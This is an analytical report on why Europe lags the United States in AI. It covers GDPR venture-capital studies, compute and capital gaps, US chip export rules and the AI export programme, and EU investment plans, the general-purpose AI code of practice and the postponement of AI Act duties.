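In September 2024, a month after the AI Act entered into force, Mario Draghi published *The future of European competitiveness*, a report for the European Commission. He argued that Europe's productivity had fallen behind America's mainly because Europe had missed the digital revolution. Encompass' *AI can still be a headwind for the EU economy* repeats his best-known comparison, that nobody had built an EU company worth more than €100 billion from scratch in the previous fifty years, while all six American companies worth more than €1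 trillion were founded in that period.

Draghi blamed several things. European start-ups faced 27 national markets and could not find enough capital to grow, so many of the best moved to the United States. Industry paid two to three times the American price for electricity. The EU also had about 100 laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Draghi criticised the EU's data protection law and the AI Act, but he treated them as one part of a larger failure.

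Draghi called for an additional €750–800 billion of investment a year, or 4.4 to 4.7 percent of the EU's output in 2023. The Marshall Plan, which helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War, came to 1 to 2 percent a year. Draghi's figure covers energy, defence and industry as well as digital technology, so it is not an estimate of what catching up in AI would cost. He expected private investors to supply much of the money, which is why he emphasised capital markets so heavily.

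Business groups had made many of these complaints for years, and European officials could dismiss them as lobbying. Draghi was harder to dismiss because he had run the European Central Bank during the euro crisis and the Commission's own president had asked him for the report. He also tied technology to things European voters already valued, arguing that without faster growth the EU could not pay for its welfare states, climate goals and defence all at once. When Trump won the American election two months later, relying on American suppliers began to look riskier too. Easing the rules became a respectable position in Brussels, and the EU acted on it in 2025 and 2026.

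### How much did regulation contribute?

American critics of European rules argue first that compliance burdens small companies. ITIF (2025), a think tank in Washington, makes this point about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Critics also argue that investors who are unsure what a regulator will allow may put their money elsewhere, and that the worst damage would never appear in statistics because nobody can count the companies that founders decided not to start.

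The GDPR has become the main test case because it took effect on a single date, in May 2018, and investors' records cover the periods before and after. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, compared venture capital deals in the EU with deals in the United States and the rest of the world. Suppose European start-ups closed 100 deals a month both before and after the law, while American start-ups went from 200 to 250. At the American rate of growth, Europe would have reached 125, so the estimated effect of the law is a 20 percent fall. The comparison removes anything that affects both sides equally, such as a worldwide slump, but not a boom that happens only in America.

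A study of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation found that the number of monthly venture deals in the EU fell by 26.1 percent relative to the United States after the law took effect in 2018. The drop was largest among newer companies, those that depended on data and those that sold to consumers. It was much smaller between 2016, when the EU adopted the law, and 2018. This pattern is what one would expect if the law caused the drop, which makes the study fairly persuasive.

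The main limit is that the data end less than a year after the law took effect, as INFORMS, the journal's publisher, makes clear. Some investors may simply have been waiting to see how regulators behaved. In ITIF's summary, venture investment has fallen by 26 percent since the EU enacted the GDPR, which makes an early drop in the number of deals sound like a lasting loss of money. IAPP's *Academic report* puts the overall decline at 36 percent but adds that investment in European start-ups working on privacy and security rose by half.

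A second study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), looked at American investors in particular, using deals from 2014 to 2019. After the law took effect, the monthly number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63 percent compared with deals in American ventures, and the amounts invested fell by 13.15 percent, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. The loss came to about $1.58 billion a year. Investors turned to companies nearer home, and when they did invest in Europe, they more often joined groups led by a European investor, which offset part of the decline.

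These numbers may still change. A later version by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), a partly different team, puts more weight on American investors giving up the role of lead or sole investor, which matters because lead investors choose companies and often advise them. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary of the research, includes a graph showing that European investors also cut back on American ventures after 2018. Some American ventures sell in Europe and must obey the GDPR too, but the drop may be a sign that something besides the law affected investment.

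Even taken at face value, the effect of $1.58 billion is only 0.6 percent of the $265 billion gap between American and European private AI investment in 2025. The comparison is a little unfair to the critics, since venture capital was a smaller business in 2018 and a start-up that failed to raise money then might have been large by now. But the missing companies would have had to grow enormously to account for the rest of the gap.

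Nobody can yet test the AI Act in the same way, because its duties take effect in stages and those for general-purpose models have applied for little more than a year. When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, it forecast that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that checking the system would add up to €7,500 more, for a total of as much as 8.5 percent of its value. The forecast covered applications such as recruitment tools, not frontier models.

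Delayed products are easier to see. Besides the disputes over Google's Bard and Meta's image model, Apple brought its AI features to American iPhones in October 2024 and to European ones about five months later, a delay it blamed on the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. Such delays disadvantage European users and European companies that want to build on the products. But they do not explain why Europe has so few AI developers of its own, since the absence of an American competitor, if anything, gives European developers an opening. The adoption figures also suggest that delays have not kept European businesses from using AI, although a survey of users does not show whether they have the newest version.

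A better way to check the AI Act's role is to compare the countries it covers with those outside it. The next table uses Stanford HAI's totals to show how many times larger American private AI investment was than each ally's, for 2013 to 2024 combined and for 2025.

| | 2013–2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 17 times | 48 times |
| Canada | 31 times | 67 times |
| Germany | 36 times | 73 times |
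| France | 42 times | 66 times |
| Japan | 80 times | 258 times |

The gap was already huge in the first period, most of which came before the AI Act entered into force. In 2025 the gap roughly tripled for Britain and Japan, which had nothing like the Act, while it doubled for Germany and grew by a little over half for France. A few large deals can change these numbers substantially, so the order of the countries means little. Still, if the Act were the cause, one would expect Britain and Japan to have kept up better than France.

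Critics can fairly reply that even if the AI Act did not cause Europe's lag, decades of other rules may have. An economy that never produced its own Google would naturally have trouble producing its own OpenAI. Britain is also an imperfect comparison, because it kept the GDPR when it left the EU. The timing rules out only the narrow claim that Europe was ahead in AI and lost its lead because of regulation.

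European defenders of the rules also argue that, whatever the numbers, the purpose of the GDPR is to protect people, and that this protection may be worth having fewer deals. They add that a single European law can cost less to comply with than 27 national ones. Both points are reasonable, but they don't establish how large a drop in deals would be too large. Judging that would require measuring what the rules have achieved as carefully as economists have measured their effect on venture capital.

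### Capital, electricity, talent and the cloud

Finance explains more of the American lead. Jia and colleagues note that venture capital amounts to about 0.2 percent of output in the EU and 0.7 percent in the United States. The shortage is worst for companies that are already growing. In 2025, Europe had about one newly funded AI company for every three in America, but its companies received only $7 for every $100 that American ones did. So Europeans start AI companies but then fail to raise the hundreds of millions, or billions, of dollars that training large models requires. The European tracker also reports an OECD count that puts EU venture capital at 12 percent of the American level instead of 5 percent, which is still a large gap.

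A shortage of European capital cannot fully explain the American lead, because American funds could back Mistral as easily as OpenAI. They may prefer OpenAI because it has more customers. Early in 2026, OpenAI's sales were running at about $25 billion a year and Mistral's at $400 million, according to rough figures from Stanford HAI.

High electricity prices, another popular explanation, matter less than delays in Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's financial model of data centres. They estimate that opening a 100-megawatt American facility one year late would cost its owner more than $500 million over the facility's lifetime, or over 5 percent of its value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less. Chips account for most of the expense and cost about the same everywhere, so a company does better to pay more for power and start earning sooner.

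According to this model, the problem is the wait for permits and grid connections. Germany, with the longest waits, ranked last. Finland, which is also under the AI Act, ranked near the top, behind only the United Arab Emirates, the United States and possibly Canada. This partly supports critics of regulation, since slow permits are a regulatory failure, but the rules at fault cover planning and electricity, and relaxing the AI Act would not shorten the wait. The model also deals only with where to put data centres, so it does little to explain why a laboratory in Paris could not rent computers in Finland.

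The effect of Europe's fragmented single market is harder to test. A start-up in Lyon that wants German customers faces another language and different tax, employment and insolvency laws, while a Californian company can sell to 340 million people at once. These barriers surely slow growth. But Britain, Canada and Japan each have one national market and are also far behind, so the size of the home market may matter more than its internal borders.

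Europe's share of graduates in science and engineering is 13 percent higher than America's, but its retention rate for top AI researchers is only 68 percent of the American rate. A fifth as many of these researchers work in the EU as in the United States. New emigration cannot explain why the gap grew so much in 2025, because the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI. Most of those who left earlier have stayed in the United States, and others, including many at Google DeepMind, work for American companies without leaving Europe.

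The American cloud companies' head start is the explanation that best fits the timing. Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006. By the time large language models needed enormous data centres, Amazon, Microsoft and Google already had the sites, the engineers, the business customers and enough profit to pay for more. They could also buy or finance promising laboratories, as Google did with DeepMind in 2014, four years before the GDPR took effect. The head start would also explain why the United States pulled away from all its allies at once in 2025, whatever their laws. It doesn't explain why Europe had no such companies, but the problems with capital and the single market that Draghi complained about are probably much of the reason.

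Closing a lead of this kind is expensive. In September 2026, a group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager proposed that Europe should have 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030 (Stanciuc, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year*, 2026). World capacity has more than tripled each year since 2022. Even if it only doubled each year from 2026 to 2030, it would grow sixteenfold, and Europe would need about 48 times its present capacity to triple its share.

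## 2025 to early 2026: the United States makes AI dominance its policy

Outside China, nearly every company that trains large models uses American-designed chips. The American government can therefore affect who builds data centres abroad by deciding which exports to license. In its last week in office, the Biden administration introduced a licensing system to do this worldwide. President Trump dropped it. He wanted other countries to buy as much American AI as possible, and he pressed them not to regulate it.

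### The AI diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025 the Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies were buying them through foreign subsidiaries or renting computers in data centres abroad. The rule required a licence to send such chips to any country, with exemptions for countries Commerce trusted. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a guide to the rule by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes three groups of countries.

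| Group | Members | Advanced chips allowed, 2025 to 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured allies | 18, including all six of America's G7 partners | No limit |
| Capped countries | Most of the world, including 17 EU members | About 50,000 per country, or 100,000 if the government signed a security agreement with Washington |
| Embargoed countries | China, Russia, Iran and about 20 others | None, with rare exceptions |

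The country caps had large exceptions. According to the outgoing White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards a country's cap, which exempted most orders from universities and hospitals. A company in a capped country could also apply for certification and buy up to 320,000 chips over two years if it met American security standards. Gibson Dunn reports that Commerce set the limits for certified companies to keep those companies about a year behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models.

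Big cloud companies faced different limits. To build freely around the world, they could put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one capped country and no more than 25 percent outside the favoured group, and American companies had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with a million chips could therefore install up to 70,000 in Poland and up to 250,000 in all the capped countries together, but had to keep at least 500,000 at home. France and Germany could buy as many chips as they liked, but they could not have attracted most of Microsoft's or Google's capacity. The White House said it wanted to keep "frontier training at home".

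Washington also applied different chip export rules to different EU members. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Polish research institute PISM, counted ten EU members among the favoured allies. Greece, Portugal, Luxembourg and every country that had joined since 2004 faced caps on advanced chips. Officially the choice depended on how well a country controlled its own exports and how closely its policies matched American ones, but PISM found the criteria unclear. The Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market". Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič of the European Commission argued in a *Joint Statement* that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk.

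The immediate harm would have been small. Poland had about 5,000 advanced chips, a tenth of its cap. A country running 50,000 H100s in one place at 40 percent utilization could train a model with 10²⁶ operations in about two months. PISM worried more about the long run, when 50,000 chips would no longer be enough to train a leading model and Poland might have to import one.

The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's help. Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations would have required a licence, although American and favoured companies could send them to most countries without one if they kept them in a secure facility. Published weights were exempt, as were those of any closed model weaker than the best open one. Commerce also claimed authority over models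 trained abroad on chips subject to American controls. For example, a French company that trained a large closed model in Sweden using such chips could have needed American permission to send its weights to a customer in China.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) justifies the decision on the grounds that the requirements would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by demoting them to "second-tier status". Suppliers had complained about the rule, as had allies. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Nvidia and Oracle had warned that the limits could be catastrophic for the American industry.

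Repealing the diffusion rule took another eighteen months. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). In May, Congress's audit office found that the diffusion rule was still law, although nobody enforced it (GAO, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026).

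Commerce finally deleted most of it in November 2026, including the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the department also added new licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which it regards as smuggling risks, and for data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies. Trump's officials had come to share Biden's worry about China renting chips abroad, but they did not bring back the ranking of allies. The weights control never had any practical effect, and Washington had already used other means in June 2026 to cut foreigners off from two American models.

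### Trump's first orders and the Paris summit

On his first day in office, 20 January 2025, Trump cancelled Biden's 2023 order on AI, ending its requirement to report large training runs and test results. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made it national policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance". Agencies had to review everything they had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or repeal whatever hindered this goal. Trump also called for AI systems free of ideological bias and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

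Nothing replaced the reporting duties. In a later order (Federal Register, 2025), Trump called Biden's policy an attempt to "paralyze this industry". That is a strong description of an order that required no licences or safety tests, though companies may reasonably have feared that stricter rules would follow.

Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy to foreign leaders on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, which followed earlier summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: making American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias and making sure workers benefit. Vance compared AI to the steam engine and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry (Adamson and Madhani, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the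 invention of the steam engine'*, 2025). He also said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (transcript in The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*).

Vance also argued that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should check whether the rules would protect the public or the company. Small competitors often cannot afford to comply. Mistral's supporters had made a similar argument in 2023. It is a good argument against some laws, but it is weaker against rules that apply only above a very high compute threshold, because few small companies can pay for that much training. Vance also criticized the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which he thought imposed heavy costs on American companies. He urged governments to buy American AI and to be wary of cheap technology from authoritarian states.

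The summit's declaration required very little of its signatories. It called for AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy. It also called on governments to narrow digital divides, avoid market concentration, protect workers and make AI environmentally sustainable. About 60 countries signed, including China, India, Canada, Japan, France, Germany and Italy, but the United States and Britain refused.

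Washington published no formal explanation, and Vance's attack on international regulation is the nearest thing to one. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Downing Street denied that it was following the Americans. If both governments meant what they said, their complaints were nearly opposite, since Vance thought the summit process leaned too far towards regulation, while Britain wanted more about the dangers. Their joint refusal was therefore weak evidence of a common position, but it left both the country with the G7's strongest developer and the country with its best-known safety institute off the list.

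### The AI Action Plan and the fight with the states

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It recommends more than 90 federal actions, many of which involve construction. Agencies would speed up permits for data centres, open federal land to them, strengthen the electricity grid and train more electricians. The plan also encourages developers to publish open-weight models. Agencies would buy only language models they consider free of ideological bias, and the government would consider a state's AI rules before giving it certain federal funds.

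The plan supports safety research more than Vance's speech might suggest. It recommends funding work on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its answers), on keeping AI systems under control and on making them robust against attack. The renamed American safety institute was to test frontier models for dangers involving cyberattacks and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Laboratories with federal funding were to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. However, officials were to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk, and the plan does not require developers to test models before releasing them.

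Some American states did want to regulate AI. The House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it in the summer of 2025 by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws it considered unlawful, and the Commerce Department to list burdensome ones. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. He also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

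The order's main example was Colorado's law on high-risk AI. Trump argued that the law's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers. The law resembles the EU's rules for high-risk uses, while California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is closer to the EU's duties for model developers. SB 53 requires the largest frontier companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, about a week after Trump's order.

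The administration argued that a start-up cannot follow fifty sets of rules. This is a fair objection to state laws on recruitment or lending, where many companies develop or use AI. It is less convincing against California's SB 53, whose full requirements apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Only the courts or Congress can cancel a state law, so a presidential order could not stop SB 53 from taking effect as planned in January 2026. The dispute over state laws mattered to the allies because these laws were the only binding American rules that resembled Europe's duties for frontier developers.

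### How the export programme works

Alongside the Action Plan, Trump signed an order to promote exports of what his officials call the "full-stack" American AI package. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) announced a Commerce Department programme to support such packages if they comply with export controls. The aim, as quoted by CyberScoop, is worldwide adoption of "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models". This would be an American counterpart to the Brussels effect, with buyers adopting American standards along with the equipment.

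The programme's rules, in the Federal Register (2026), invited groups of companies to apply between 1 April and 30 June 2026. A group did not need a foreign customer yet. It had to offer products in five layers:

- chips, servers, cloud services and other infrastructure
- data pipelines and labelling
- AI models
- security for the models and systems
- applications for a field such as health care or education.

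A buyer could still take only some of the layers. An American company with an American parent had to lead each group, so the US subsidiary of a German software company could join a group but not lead one.

At least 51 percent of the value of a package's hardware had to come from manufacturing in the United States. This may be hard to achieve because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips in Taiwan. Whether a package qualifies depends largely on how the Commerce Department counts American inputs and services, and the department can grant exceptions.

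American persons or companies must normally own at least 51 percent of the company that develops the model. Open-weight models need only an American company to install, adapt, secure and support them. Chinese models are excluded in both cases, as are members and subcontractors from China or any other "country of concern".

Allied developers can get an exemption as "National Champion Enterprises", but only in their own countries and in exceptional cases. Mistral, for example, could supply a closed model for a package sold in France but not for one sold in Germany. The German package could include an open-weight Mistral model if an American company deployed and supported it. These terms give an ally's best company a place in its home market but keep it from using the American programme to expand abroad. The exemption is a real concession to a government that wants a domestic supplier, but it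 does very little for one that wants a European competitor to OpenAI.

The chosen packages go onto a menu that American diplomats show to foreign buyers. They may also get faster export licensing and referrals to federal lenders, though Commerce guarantees neither a licence nor a loan. In July the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications. Commerce official David Fogel said this was three times the department's estimate, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Other officials worried that they had too few staff for the work.

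The number of applications shows that American companies want government help with sales, but not whether foreign buyers want the packages. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government should use the programme as a tool of economic statecraft and stop it from becoming a way to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. A fair test would therefore be how many buyers choose an American package who would otherwise have chosen a Chinese one.

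Commerce named the first 33 groups on 16 November 2026, under the programme's new name, American SI Exports. In one of them, the software company Salesforce offers its own cloud platform and AI agents, which run on its own models and other companies' (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with single deals without offering all five layers.

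### Tariffs, technology deals and Pax Silica

Trump also used trade pressure, a much blunter tool, against foreign regulation. In February 2025 he threatened tariffs on countries that taxed or fined American technology companies in ways he considered unfair. Canada dropped its digital services tax at the end of June, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

The EU resisted more strongly. In a joint statement with Washington in August 2025, it accepted a 15 percent American tariff on most of its goods, said it intended to buy $40 billion of American AI chips and agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", though the two sides did not agree on what those were. The Commission insisted that its digital laws were not negotiable, and within days Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he disliked. In November, Commerce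 Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. In December, the US trade representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral, SAP and Spotify among the possible targets.

Most of this anger concerned the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which governs competition on large platforms. The AI Act was a smaller part of the quarrel, though American diplomats had objected in the spring to the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose models. Whether the pressure changed European policy on AI is also hard to prove. At about the time of Vance's speech in Paris, the Commission withdrew a proposal on liability for harm caused by AI. Dataconomy reported that Virkkunen denied any American influence and said the aim was to make Europe more competitive. Her denial is plausible, because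 the withdrawal appeared in a yearly work programme that officials must have prepared earlier, and Draghi had already argued within Europe for fewer rules. But by the end of 2025, any European decision to relax a digital rule looked like a concession, whether or not American pressure had caused it.

Britain and Japan sought closer ties with the United States. During Trump's state visit in September 2025, Britain signed a Technology Prosperity Deal covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, and American technology companies announced about £31 billion of investment there. Japan signed a similar agreement in October, which includes cooperation on AI exports and on policies that favour innovation. Under both agreements, the countries' safety institutes are to work together on measurement and standards.

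Neither agreement is binding. In December the United States suspended the British one because it was unhappy with progress in the wider trade talks, including on Britain's digital services tax and food standards. The suspension made cooperation on AI standards depend on trade disputes about other matters, such as food. Britain had avoided European-style AI regulation, but this did not prevent the suspension.

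That same December the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that promise to cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. They want to depend less on China, which refines most of the world's rare earths and has restricted their export. Japan and Britain were among the first to sign its declaration, and the EU and Canada attended as guests. India joined in February 2026. The EU and several European governments followed in June, when American officials in Washington announced a wider set of projects (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*). In August the State Department added a scheme to speed up trade in AI-related goods between allies, according to *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (PYMNTS, 2026).

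The United States needs its allies to make chips, because the EU has ASML and Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and materials. A country that controls one layer of the supply chain has some protection if another country threatens to withhold a different layer, but the allies have no such leverage with frontier models.

### From Kananaskis to New Delhi

The G7's statements changed along with American policy. At Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, the leaders published a statement on AI for prosperity. They promised to help governments and small businesses adopt AI, deal with its demand for energy, prepare workers and help developing countries take part. The statement also uses the word "trustworthy" and refers to mitigating harm.

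In 2023 the G7's Hiroshima code had asked developers of the strongest AI systems to test them before release, report incidents and protect their weights. The Kananaskis statement left this voluntary code in place but added no further requests, and almost all of its promises were about using AI. Canada, the host, had its own reasons to emphasise adoption, since its businesses were slow to take up AI. But the G7 works by consensus, so firmer language on frontier models would have needed Trump's agreement, which was unlikely four months after the Paris summit.

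By February 2026 the international summits had moved in the same direction, and the United States was willing to sign again. The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi produced a voluntary declaration on wider access to AI, economic growth, skills and "secure, trustworthy and robust" systems. More than 80 countries and organisations endorsed it, including the United States, Britain and China. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser and head of the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. He also promoted the export programme and argued that a country could be sovereign by owning and using the best available technology, without making all of it at home.

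Kratsios had taken a similar position in 2020, when he brought the United States into the Global Partnership on AI after making sure that the partnership could not set standards. American officials will join an international body or sign a text if it leaves them free to decide their own rules. The New Delhi declaration left them that freedom and set no limits on what companies could train or release.

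### The administration's own case

Trump's officials think AI will make Americans much richer if companies can build quickly. The order against state laws credits removing federal barriers with "trillions of dollars of investments". It also treats AI leadership as necessary for national security. On this view, whoever has the best models will have the best cyber defences and weapons, and a democracy should get those models before its enemies do. "This is a race America has to win," Fogel said of the export programme.

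Competition with China is central to the argument. Businesses and governments that build their services on one country's chips and models will find it expensive to switch. If the world adopts Chinese technology, Beijing will gain influence over standards, data and supply, and American companies will lose the revenue that pays for the next generation of models. Caps on chip sales to friendly countries could push those customers towards Huawei, a Chinese maker of AI chips. In this account, burdensome safety rules would slow American developers but not their Chinese competitors.

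Most allied governments also fear depending on China, and a French hospital would probably rather rely on Microsoft than on Huawei. But allies have less reason to want American dominance. An ally can want the democracies to stay ahead and still want its own supplier, or a say in how the leading companies behave. Washington mostly offered access to American products, and the tariff threats and the suspended British deal showed buyers that it could attach new conditions later.

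The administration also sometimes put other aims ahead of the race. In January 2026 it began allowing sales of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, to approved customers in China in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. Supporters argued that Chinese developers who could buy American chips would stay dependent on them, leaving Huawei with fewer customers. Critics replied that China's main shortage was computing power and that the sales would ease it. If the critics are right, the government was helping China compete while asking its allies to accept fewer rules for the sake of the race.

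## 2025 and 2026: the European Union invests and eases its rules

In 2025 and 2026 the EU set large targets for investment in AI and postponed much of the AI Act, giving companies that build AI into lifts or recruitment software more time to comply. It left unchanged the Act's duties for developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Google, and began to enforce them in August 2026.

### InvestAI and the gigafactories

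European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, at the February 2025 Paris summit where Vance criticised European rules. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this over five years through a business group, the EU AI Champions Initiative. The Commission promised to raise the other €50 billion, initially from existing programmes, so not all of the public money was new. The private pledges are hard to check because an investor can count money it would have spent in Europe anyway.

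The most concrete part of InvestAI is a plan for AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training and running AI models. The Commission at first wanted four, each with about 100,000 of the latest chips. Its informal call for ideas in 2025 drew 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries, according to the European Commission's *AI Gigafactories*. EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, did not launch the formal call until 30 July 2026. By then the plan had grown to as many as seven sites, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

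Groups of companies, investors and public bodies will build and run the gigafactories, and EuroHPC and national governments will buy computing time from these groups. Several years of guaranteed sales should make it easier for the groups to borrow the rest of the money they need. era.gv.at's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) puts the public contribution at up to €10 billion and the expected private investment at €20 billion or more. The EU's own share could reach €5 billion, since eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* gives a maximum of €500 million for each of four projects and €1 billion for each of three larger ones. Most of the public money is to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

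By early December 2026 EuroHPC had not chosen a winner. In November it extended one of the call's two deadlines to 4 February 2027, because governments needed more time to secure the money in their national budgets (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). The sites should begin operating within 18 months of selection, so the first is unlikely to open before the second half of 2028. Until then European researchers and companies can use EuroHPC's 12 existing supercomputers and 19 smaller "AI factories", which offer free support to start-ups and small businesses.

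Each gigafactory must have at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the strongest of those AI factories. If the benchmark is JUPITER, a German supercomputer with about 24,000 such chips, each site would need at least 72,000, and seven sites would need at least 500,000 or so. A newer chip might have the computing power of two or three H100s, so the seven sites could roughly double the EU's current computing capacity. That would help European laboratories, but world capacity is growing so fast that Europe's share may well shrink before the first site opens. The whole €30 billion is about a twentieth of what the biggest American technology companies expected to spend on computing clusters in 2026 alone.

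The gigafactories will also run largely on American chips. After the 2025 trade deal with Washington, the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the hardware, according to *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (cde.ual.es). The letters may speed up delivery, but they cannot override American export controls.

President Macron announced a separate €109 billion for France at the Paris summit. Nearly all of it was private and much was foreign, including €30–50 billion from the United Arab Emirates for a data-centre campus and €20 billion from Brookfield, a Canadian investment company. Adding the French and European totals could count some of the same money twice. The backers of the Emirati campus, at Fouju near Paris, did not expect to open it until 2028. Mistral moved faster on a smaller project, borrowing $830 million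 in March 2026 to equip a data centre south of Paris with almost 14,000 Nvidia chips.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and reduce the risks, but it gives little detail on how. Independent experts spent most of a year writing a code of practice to provide that detail. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the requirements took effect. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for every developer of a general-purpose model, while its chapter on safety and security is only for those whose models pose systemic risk.

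A company that follows the safety chapter starts by writing down how much risk it will accept. For each model, it must consider at least four dangers:

- help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- serious cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale
- loss of human control over the model.

The company then tests the model, normally with independent evaluators. If the risk is above the company's own limit, it must add safeguards or hold the model back. The company must give the AI Office a report with the evidence and the reasoning by the time the model goes on sale.

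Companies must also protect the model's weights and report serious incidents. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

Each company still chooses its own limit, as it did under the promises made at Seoul in 2024, but it now has to justify that limit to a regulator that can ask for more evidence.

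OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter and complained that the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. He was partly right, since the Act requires evaluations but does not expressly require outside evaluators. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

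Meta must comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the code. OpenAI signed and can point to the code as its way of complying, while Meta has to show the AI Office some other way. Signing does not mean that OpenAI is presumed to comply, however. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

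### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (19 November 2025) proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI. European standards bodies were late with the technical standards for complying with the rules, and several countries had not yet set up the authorities to supervise companies. Without the standards, a maker of recruitment software, for example, would have had to guess what counted as suitable training data.

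The Commission wanted the rules to start once the standards were ready, with a final deadline if the standards were delayed. The European Parliament and the member governments preferred fixed dates, which companies can plan around. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

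| Duty | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment, education and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
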